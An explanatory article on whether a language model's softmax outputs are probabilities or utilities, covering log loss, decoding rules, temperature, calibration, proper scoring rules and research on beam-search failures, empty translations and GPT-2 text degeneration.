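# Do language models output probabilities or utilities?

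## How a language model scores and chooses text

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a number for every piece of text that might come next, and software uses these numbers to build sentences one piece at a time. Chatbots, translation systems and programming assistants use language models. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable values called parameters. Training on a large body of text sets these parameters.

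Textbooks describe a language model's output numbers as probabilities. Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, proposed that the network's scores work instead as utilities, the numbers economists use to represent preferences. The two sides disagree about what the results mean, though they agree about the arithmetic inside the model. This matters in practice because some ways of using the numbers make sense only if they are probabilities.

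### From a sentence to a probability

Language models work on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, follow the words "So long and thanks for" through a model whose vocabulary they cut down to four tokens. The network computes one raw score for each token, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add to 1:

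$$P(\text{token } a) = \frac{e^{\text{logit of } a}}{\text{sum of } e^{\text{logit}} \text{ over all tokens}}$$

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit also gets the highest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", and e to the power of 0.3 is about 1.35, so "all" is about 1.35 times as probable as "the".

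Suppose the software picks "all". It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer passage, which produces a fresh set of logits and a fresh set of probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is the product of the two steps, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same rule covers an output of any length. Writing x for the given text and y for an output made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

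$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \dots$$

where the bar means "given". Models that build text this way are autoregressive: each prediction depends on the tokens already in place. The output stops at a special end marker, which has its own logit and its own probability like any other token, so the decision to stop counts in the product too. Products of this kind shrink quickly. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each give an output with a probability of about one in a million, and there may be nothing wrong with that output.

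### What training adjusts

Training starts from real text, where the next token is always known. The method is maximum likelihood: adjust the parameters so that the model gives the training text as high a probability as possible. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the objective has a simple form,

$$\text{choose } w \text{ to maximise } \sum_t \log P_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where w stands for the parameters, y_t is the token that actually came at position t, y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. Put a minus sign in front and the same quantity becomes the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which training makes as small as possible. If the text continues with "all", the four-token model above incurs a loss of about 0.8 at that position. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5. A model that has had only this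 training is a base model, as distinct from the chatbots that developers make out of base models by further training on instructions and on people's preferences.

The University of Cambridge lecture notes *Probabilistic deep learning* present softmax with log loss as ordinary statistics, in which one assumes that the answer is a random draw from a list of options and fits the chances by maximum likelihood. On average, log loss is lowest when the model's numbers equal the true chances, which is the main theoretical support for calling those numbers probabilities. The training text, however, contains no probabilities, only the one token that occurred at each position. Any graded number the model gives to the alternatives has to come from many such observations in similar contexts.

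### Choosing an output

The scores alone do not determine which text appears on the screen. The software also needs a decoding rule, and two rules can pick different texts from the same scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) built a toy model in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that shows how, although they used it to study another problem. The model has two tokens, here called A and B, and every output is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. If the first token is A, the probabilities for the second are the same. If the first token is B, the second is also B with probability 0.99.

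| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.51 × 0.51 | 0.260 |
| AB | 0.51 × 0.49 | 0.250 |
| BA | 0.49 × 0.01 | 0.005 |
| BB | 0.49 × 0.99 | 0.485 |

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step. Here it takes A twice, producing an output with probability 0.26. The most probable whole output is BB, at nearly twice that. Greedy decoding misses BB because A is two percentage points more probable than B at the first step, and it chooses the first token without taking the second step's probabilities into account.

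MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding chooses the single most probable whole output, which is the mode of the model's distribution. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, treats greedy decoding as a rough approximation to MAP decoding. Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, recommends greedy decoding as a default to try because it needs only one run of the network per token and still avoids low-probability outputs. Searching for the exact mode is a much larger task because each additional position multiplies the number of possible outputs by the size of the vocabulary.

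Beam search lies between the two. At each step it extends each of the k partial outputs it has kept with every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best k. With k = 1 this is greedy decoding. With k = 2 on the toy model, it keeps both A and B after the first step, compares all four outputs at the second, and finds BB. A larger k generally finds more probable outputs. In a long text, though, a beam of practical size can still drop the opening words of the mode and never recover them.

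Unlike these rules, pure sampling involves chance. It draws each token at random with exactly the model's probabilities. A thousand runs of the toy model would give roughly 485 copies of BB, 260 of AA, 250 of AB and 5 of BA. Drawing token by token has the same effect as drawing whole outputs from the table, so the frequencies in a large set of samples approximate the model's distribution, including its rare and odd outputs.

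Most systems that sample also let the user set a temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. Jurafsky and Martin give the results for their four tokens:

| Next token | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

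Temperature 1 is pure sampling. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as it rises, all tokens move towards being equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro note that temperature can also be applied without logits, by raising each probability to a power (squaring it, for temperature 0.5) and dividing by the new total.

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens at a given step, but it can change the order of whole outputs. At a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power, A's share at the first step of the toy model grows from 0.51 to about 0.69. AA then has a probability of about 0.48 and BB only 0.31, so the mode moves from BB to AA. Applying the temperature to whole outputs would keep BB in front, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that this requires a sum over every possible output, which is why ordinary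 systems work token by token. Greedy decoding depends only on the order of the tokens at each step, while MAP decoding, sampling and any beam search with k above 1 also depend on how far apart the probabilities are.

### Calibration

If the numbers a language model outputs are probabilities, one can check them against what happens. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen.

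| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Ann | 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Ben | 45% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben only repeats the base rate, the overall share of rainy days, so nobody could use his forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test of a forecaster. Log loss is a stricter test and distinguishes the two, with an average loss of about 0.56 for Ann and 0.69 for Ben.

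A language model's probabilities can be calibrated for single tokens but badly wrong for whole sequences. Next-token probabilities are calibrated if tokens given a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time. A model that ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language meets this standard. But if "the" has a frequency of 5%, the product rule gives "the the the" a probability of one in 8,000, while real writers almost never produce that string. Sequence probabilities are calibrated if complete outputs occur as often as the product of their token probabilities implies, and small errors compound in that product. Overestimating each of 100 token probabilities by a relative 1% inflates the product by a factor of 2.7. Whole-sequence calibration is also hard to measure, because most long sentences occur once or not at all.

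People who ask a model a question usually want to know whether the answer is right, however it is worded. Asked for the capital of France, a model might produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. If these three had probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model's confidence in Paris would be 0.7. In practice, they sample many answers to each question at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each one to a short standard form, and use the share of the most common form as the confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is correct, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model could pass this test while misjudging how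 often people say "It's Paris" instead of "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues also define calibration relative to a particular collection of questions, so a good score on trivia does not show that the model is calibrated on mathematics.

### Order and size

Utility functions can be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal function only ranks options, so any transformation that keeps the order preserves its meaning. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the scores 3, 2 and 1 describe these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In a cardinal function, the differences also have meaning, so one can say that the step from water to coffee is twice the step from coffee to tea. The only transformations that preserve this meaning are changes of zero point and unit, like those used to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

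As ordinal utilities, the four logits from the textbook example (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5) are equivalent to 4, 3, 2 and 1, because the order is the same. But softmax turns the two sets into different probabilities, giving "all" 0.44 with the first and 0.64 with the second. Reading logits as inputs to a probability is even stricter than reading them as cardinal utilities, because it also fixes the unit. Doubling every logit only changes the unit of a cardinal utility function, but it is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5, which changes every probability in the table.

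Suppose Carla takes Ann's forecasts, squares the chances of rain and of no rain, and divides each by their total so that they add to 1 again. A forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and a forecast of 20% becomes about 6%. Carla still ranks the days exactly as Ann does, and anyone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% takes it on the same days. But her forecasts are no longer calibrated. It rains on 70% of her 84% days and on 20% of her 6% days, and her average log loss is 0.65, compared with Ann's 0.56. Engineers use the same kind of rescaling to restore calibration. Mattei and Loureiro describe how they repair an overconfident classifier by fitting a single temperature to fresh examples, which corrects its stated confidence without changing any of its answers. A system can therefore make good decisions even when the numbers behind them are bad probabilities.

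On the standard reading, a softmax output of 0.7 estimates how often that token comes next in similar contexts, and calibration is a proper test of that estimate. Huang and Yuan read the logits as an ordinal utility function, which ranks tokens by preference without estimating their frequencies. A third reading treats the same scores as both utilities and log-probabilities.

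## Why maximum likelihood should produce true probabilities

The main support for the probability reading is a theorem that average log loss is lowest when the model's outputs equal the true probabilities. To prove this for a single context, let p_a be the true probability that token a comes next and q_a the probability the model assigns to it.

### Entropy and divergence

Token a occurs with chance p_a, and when it occurs the model incurs a loss of −log q_a. The expected loss splits into two parts:

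$$-\sum_a p_a \log q_a \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. Training can only reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is never negative. To see why, note that the logarithm of a positive number z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting q_a/p_a in place of z gives

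$$-\text{KL} \;=\; \sum_a p_a \log \frac{q_a}{p_a} \;\le\; \sum_a p_a \left(\frac{q_a}{p_a} - 1\right) \;=\; \sum_a q_a - \sum_a p_a \;=\; 0$$

The divergence is zero only if every ratio q_a/p_a is 1, so the true distribution is the only minimum.

A coin with a 70% chance of heads has an entropy of 0.61, using natural logarithms. The table shows the expected loss for different forecasts of heads.

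| Stated chance of heads | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.78 | 1.39 |

A forecast of 100% has an infinite expected loss, because tails will eventually come up.

A network trained on tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time can learn to forecast that probability. Each head raises the network's logit for heads slightly, by an amount proportional to 1 − q, where q is the current forecast, and each tail lowers it by an amount proportional to q. These changes cancel out on average when 0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which happens at q = 0.7. A language model can learn its next-token probabilities in the same way. If these are all correct, multiplying them by the product rule also gives the true probability of every whole output.

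### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They treat scores as rewards, but most recent literature treats them as losses, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Log loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, with its sign reversed.

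Maximum likelihood is then one case of a general method, which is to pick a strictly proper score and choose the parameters with the best average score. If the model can represent the true distribution, its parameters should approach the true ones as the data grow. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call these scores utilities. That usage has little to do with Huang and Yuan's proposal, which assigns utilities to tokens rather than to forecasts.

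Some plausible scoring rules are improper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she gives heads a probability of q on the 70% coin, her average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so she does best by claiming to be certain of heads.

Hinge loss, used in a classification method called the support vector machine, has a similar effect. If heads is labeled +1 and tails −1, and the model can output any real score, the loss is 1 minus the label times the score, or 0 if that is negative. On the 70% coin, a score of 0 has an expected loss of 1, a score of 1 has 0.6, and a score of 2 has 0.9. The best score is 1, as it would be for a coin with a 51% or 99% chance of heads. *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification*, a blog post, defends hinge loss for classification because it gets the sign right, but points out that its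 best prediction isn't a probability.

A model trained on hinge loss can therefore identify the better option without estimating how likely it is. The lecture handout *Population minimizers of different loss functions* shows that under log loss, the best score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0.85 for the 70% coin and 4.6 for a 99% coin. The size of the score matters as well as its sign, which is the main theoretical objection to the claim that log loss trains a network only to rank options.

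### From the theorem to trained networks

Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* that squared error and cross-entropy both reach their minimum when a network's outputs equal the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each class given the input. For squared error with two classes, the result goes back at least to a 1973 textbook. An output of 0.6 may therefore be exactly right if the classes overlap. Richard and Lippmann complained that their colleagues often expected outputs near 0 or 1 and took anything in between as a sign that the network needed more training. In a language model, the input is the preceding text and each token in the vocabulary is a class.

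Richard and Lippmann also trained three kinds of network on artificial data whose true posterior they knew. With 4,000 examples per class, the outputs followed the posterior closely wherever examples were common. In those regions the outputs also added to nearly 1, though the training did not force them to. Richard and Lippmann suggested that normalising functions such as softmax might be unnecessary.

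The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the true probabilities, training that finds the minimum loss, and later use on the same kind of data.

Too little data makes observed frequencies unreliable. When Richard and Lippmann cut the examples from 4,000 per class to 3,000 and then 1,000, the estimates got worse. If a context occurs only once in the training text, the loss on that text is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed. A model large enough to memorise its data can do this, even if other continuations were quite likely.

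A network that is too small can't represent the true probabilities, so training can only approximate them. Richard and Lippmann saw accuracy fall when they reduced the internal units of their networks from 24 to 12 and then 4. Even when a network is large enough, training may not reach the minimum of the loss. Small changes in the step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, affected the accuracy of Richard and Lippmann's estimates, so they had to choose it with some care.

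The fourth assumption fails when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a medical network trains on equal numbers of ill and healthy people and gives a patient an 80% chance of being ill, but only 1% of the people who use it are ill. Richard and Lippmann describe a correction that divides each output by the class's share of the training data and multiplies it by the class's share in use. This gives 0.8 / 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.016 for illness and 0.2 / 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.396 for health, so the corrected chance of illness is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.396), or about 4%. The 80% was a true probability for the population in the training data. The correction works only if the inputs for each class, ill and healthy, have the same distribution in use as in training. A language model's numbers likewise apply to the text it trained on, and no such simple formula will adjust numbers learned from web text to fit hospital notes.

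Modern software gives similar results on artificial data. Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, drew numbers from two overlapping bell curves and trained a network to predict which curve each number came from. Bayes' rule gives the exact probabilities, so Xie could compare them with the network's outputs at each stage of training.

| Curve A | Curve B | Match with the true posterior |
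|---|---|---|
| mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 3, standard deviation 1 | Nearly identical after 100 batches |
| mean 0, standard deviation 2 | mean 1, standard deviation 1 | Visible gaps after 100 batches, reasonably accurate after 1,000 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 2 | mean 3, standard deviation 1 | Still well off after 10,000 batches |

With the first pair, the chance of A falls as the number rises. In the other two pairs, A is the wider curve, so very high numbers are again more likely to come from A, and the posterior crosses 50% twice. When B is centred on 1, the upper crossing is at about 2.8, and roughly one example in 18 lies beyond it. When B is centred on 3, the upper crossing is at about 6.4, and about one example in 2,000 lies beyond it. The network learned the lower crossing within 1,000 batches but had trouble with the upper one, and Xie suggests sparse data as a likely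 reason.

An error on rare inputs hardly changes the average loss, so a network can come close to the minimum and still be badly wrong about them. This is a serious limitation for language models, since most long passages are rare.

Xie qualifies what "true" means. In these tests, the posterior exists because Xie wrote the process that generated the data. Nobody has the generating process for photographs or ordinary text, so there the outputs approximate the posterior that an ideal observer would compute if given the process. A true next-token probability for a passage that occurs only once is hypothetical to that extent. Calibration avoids part of this problem because it only requires frequencies over large groups of predictions.

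### Other proper scores

If a language model had reached the true probabilities, switching its training to another strictly proper score would not change them. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) tried two alternatives in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. If q_a is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, the Brier score is 2q_a minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, and the spherical score is q_a divided by the square root of that sum.

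Log loss is more practical than the Brier and spherical scores because it depends only on the probability of what occurred. It is the only strictly proper score with this property, up to a change of scale and an added constant. The Brier and spherical scores need the whole distribution, which is infeasible for complete texts because there are far too many of them. Shao and colleagues therefore score each token separately, where the distribution covers only the vocabulary and the minimum is still at the true probabilities.

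Among models trained from scratch on translation and summarisation, those trained with log loss learned fastest and performed best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. Shao and colleagues suspect that log loss benefits from larger gradients early in training and from settings that earlier researchers had tuned for it. In fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, the alternatives did better. The table shows translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). The figures for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, language models that Meta released in 2023, are averages over four translation tasks.

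| Model | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation model | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| English–French translation model | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

Shao and colleagues also tracked the English–German model's scores on test data while fine-tuning it with the Brier or spherical score. Both of those scores and BLEU improved, but the logarithmic score became much worse. The original model could not have matched the true probabilities, because if it had, no training could have improved its expected Brier score. All three scoring rules are optimised by the true probabilities, but they can rank imperfect models differently.

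The pull towards the minimum can also be very weak. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with label smoothing, which trains a model towards targets with a small share of probability spread evenly over all options. In their example, one of 100 options is certain, and smoothing spreads 10% of the probability. A model that puts all its probability on the certain option gets an expected spherical score of 0.9010, and one that matches the smoothed targets exactly gets 0.9011. Under the logarithmic score, the first model's expected loss is infinite.

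However, BLEU grades one translation per sentence, which Shao and colleagues found by beam search, rather than the probabilities themselves. Translations can therefore improve even when training deliberately makes the probabilities slightly wrong. Label smoothing moves the minimum of the loss away from the true probabilities, so that with 10% smoothing the forecast that minimizes the loss for the 70% coin is 68%. Yet it raised average BLEU from 32.8 to 33.9 on a set of ten smaller translation tasks.

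Strictly proper scores also work where likelihood isn't available. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) builds on Shao and colleagues' approach to train a model that predicts continuous quantities instead of tokens. The model's likelihood is intractable, so training uses another strictly proper score.

### Calibration without perfect training

A model can be calibrated without having found the true probabilities, as Ben was when he forecast a 45% chance of rain every day. The more realistic argument for the probability reading is an argument for calibration only. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument by considering what happens when someone adjusts a model's outputs using only those outputs.

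Suppose a model often gives a 70% chance, and the events in question happen 60% of the time. Its average log loss on these forecasts is

$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 = 0.696$$

Replacing every 70% with 60% reduces it to

$$-0.6 \log 0.6 - 0.4 \log 0.4 = 0.673$$

The 0.023 reduction in loss per forecast is the KL divergence between the actual frequency and the stated one. Achieving it requires no new knowledge about the individual cases, only a rule that converts the stated frequency to the actual one.

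Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing each forecast value with another number lowers its expected loss. If events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, then 70% is the best single number for that group. If they happen at a different rate, replacing 70% with that rate lowers the loss. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast value. Ben's forecasts are calibrated, so replacing his "45%" with another number would not lower his expected loss, though he could lower it by looking at the sky.

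No network is perfectly calibrated or can apply every conceivable rule to its outputs, so Błasiok and colleagues consider only gentle adjustments, which move a logit by at most 4 and move nearby logits by similar amounts. For yes-or-no outcomes, let the calibration error s be the largest average mismatch between forecasts and outcomes under any smooth weighting of the forecasts. The best gentle adjustment then reduces the log loss by between 2s² and 4s. If every forecast is 70% and the frequency is 60%, s is 0.1 and the reduction must be at least 0.02, which is consistent with the 0.023 above. Conversely, if no gentle adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01, however far the model may be from the true probabilities.

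A low loss does not always satisfy this condition. The user guide of scikit-learn, a software library, claims that logistic regression gives calibrated predictions by default because it minimises log loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the cases are negative, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true chance of a positive is 50% throughout. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the data, and the best such curve reaches about 80% at the upper end of that range. A forecast of 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher than the curve's.

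Logistic regression fails because it can't make nonlinear adjustments to its own logits. A deep network often can, since a few extra layers can represent a gentle adjustment, and the simplest adjustments may need no extra layers. For example, multiplying the weights that produce the logits by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a uniformly overconfident model could lower its loss by shrinking those weights. Błasiok and colleagues argue that well-trained networks probably have no such easy improvements left, because the training algorithm would have found them or the developers would have added a layer and trained again. They prove a version of this for an idealised training method that penalises complexity, but they call the claim informal and speculative for the algorithm that developers actually use.

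The condition also concerns the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why small early image-recognition networks were well calibrated, larger ones around 2017 were poorly calibrated, and more recent ones are often well calibrated again. The poorly calibrated networks fitted small datasets exactly, so their low training loss was little guide to their loss on new images. With massive datasets, the two losses nearly coincide. They are also close for the many language models that see each training passage only once. Nakkiran and colleagues later extended the argument from single outcomes to the meanings of whole answers.

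Calibration of this kind holds only on average across the whole range of text. Suppose events with a 70% forecast happen 80% of the time in news reports and 60% of the time in legal documents, with equal numbers of these events in each. Overall they happen 70% of the time, and no adjustment that uses only the forecast can lower the loss. But a lawyer who relied on the forecast would overestimate the probability by ten points.

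## The failures in text generation that prompted the dispute

If a translation model's probabilities are close to the true ones, its most probable outputs should be good translations, and its random samples should read like the human translations it trained on. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that neither was true of existing models. The best translations came from greedy decoding and narrow beam search. On the probability reading, these methods only approximate a search for the most probable output, using less computation. Huang and Yuan proposed the utility reading to explain why the approximations produced better translations than the full search.

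### Wider beams and worse translations

Much of the evidence comes from machine translation, where the usual score is BLEU. It measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also appear in a human translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, but even good human translators score far below 100 because two people rarely choose the same words.

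In the statistical systems that preceded neural networks, translation quality rose or leveled off as the beam widened, as expected, since a wider beam finds more probable translations. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested different beam sizes on neural systems for eight language pairs. Wider beams again found more probable translations, but in almost every case quality fell once the beam passed a certain size, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, mainly because the translations became too short.

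A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides an output's log-probability by its number of tokens to reduce the bias against long outputs. This improved the best score in five of the eight pairs and moved the best beam size to between 30 and 50 in most of them, but quality still fell with larger beams. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named the effect and reported that many researchers had seen it with beams wider than 5 or 10.

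Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found the same effect in summarisation and image captioning. The table shows their scores for beam widths from 1 to 250. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between a generated summary and a human one.

| Task | Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
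| English–German translation | BLEU | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| English–French translation | BLEU | 40.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE-1 | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.8 |

The losses from widening the beam are large only in translation. Summaries score about one point lower with the widest beam than with the best-performing one, and captions from the widest beam are still slightly better than those from greedy search.

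Cohen and Beck also looked at where wide-beam outputs depart from greedy decoding. In one of their examples, a French output begins with "comment", and the candidates for the next token are "vas" at 50%, "est" at 40% and "venu" at 5%. "Venu" is one-tenth as probable as the best token, so an output containing it can win only if later tokens are probable enough to make up for it. As the beam widens, more of the winning outputs have an improbable token like this near the start, followed by a run of highly probable ones. With a beam size of 5, the first token differed from the greedy choice in 386 of the English–German outputs. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Larger beams produced more early departures, and the additional ones mostly made the translation worse. When Cohen and Beck barred the search from taking tokens too far below the best one, in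 probability or in rank, quality no longer declined as the beam widened.

### The empty translation

Even a very wide beam may miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found it exactly. Their program starts with the probability of a translation from ordinary beam search. It then works through the alternatives and abandons any partial translation whose probability has fallen below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. An abandoned translation cannot be the mode, because each extra token lowers its probability further.

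They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model. Exact search should have given the best translations of all.

| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

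Stahlberg and Byrne found that their neural translation model gave the highest probability to an empty translation, the end marker alone, for 51.8% of sentences. Beam search did well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Even a beam of 100 missed it for 53.6% of sentences. They concluded that translation systems of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

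An empty output can be the mode, the single most probable output, and still be very rare. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in 27,000. If the end marker has a probability of one in 10,000 at the first position, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, although pure sampling would produce it only once in 10,000 attempts. The probability of a good translation shrinks as it gets longer, and in Stahlberg and Byrne's test the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

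Other networks also had empty modes, but for fewer sentences. A larger, highly tuned network of the same type, with a beam-search BLEU of 31.7, had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Two older designs, which translated slightly worse than the standard model, had empty modes for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences.

Forbidding empty outputs did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still only a third to a half as long. Fixing the length exactly worked better. On the 48% of the test set where they could run this search, the most probable translation with the same length as the human one scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search with a beam of 10. So the model's probabilities were a reasonable guide among translations of the right length, and the worst errors came from comparing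 translations of different lengths.

### Repetition and incoherence in GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) studied open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, which allows many more good outputs than translating a sentence does. They used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document, and compared them with human text.

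One prompt was a mock news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with k = 32 began with a plausible sentence about a scientific study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor with a confused story about lunch. From another prompt, about stranded whales, pure sampling produced a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". When k was 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop as soon as the prompt ended, the counterpart of the empty translation.

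The table gives each kind of text's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average log loss per token under GPT-2. A perplexity of 12 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The last column gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
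| Human | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

GPT-2 gave the repetitive text a much higher probability than human text, so poor search cannot explain the loops. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase such as "I don't know" rose each time they repeated it.

Pure sampling avoids loops, but its text is too improbable under the model. If GPT-2's probabilities were true, samples and human passages would come from the same distribution and have the same average log loss. Instead, a typical token in the samples was only about half as probable as a typical token in human text. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, here 95%. This brought the average log loss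 close to the human level. On a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to test how hard the text is to tell from human writing, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67.

The GPT-2 results are also awkward for Huang and Yuan. Greedy decoding works very well in translation, but with GPT-2 it ended in a loop in almost three-quarters of the passages. Any explanation of its success in translation must be consistent with this failure.

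### The likelihood trap

Beam search produces highly probable text, while pure sampling produces much less probable text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes between these extremes. They chose 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely different probabilities and had crowdworkers rate each on a five-point scale. If better text is more probable, the ratings should rise with probability across the whole range.

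The ratings at first rose with log-probability, as expected, and then fell. They peaked at a log-probability of about −58, or roughly one in 10²⁵. Zhang and colleagues called the decline beyond that point the likelihood trap. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was ordinary prose, and one at −23 copied the prompt. The exact position of the peak means little, because it depends on the model and the length of the text, and 100 continuations is a small set.

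Less than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were more probable than the peak, so the trap affects methods that search for probable text but hardly ever affects ordinary sampling.

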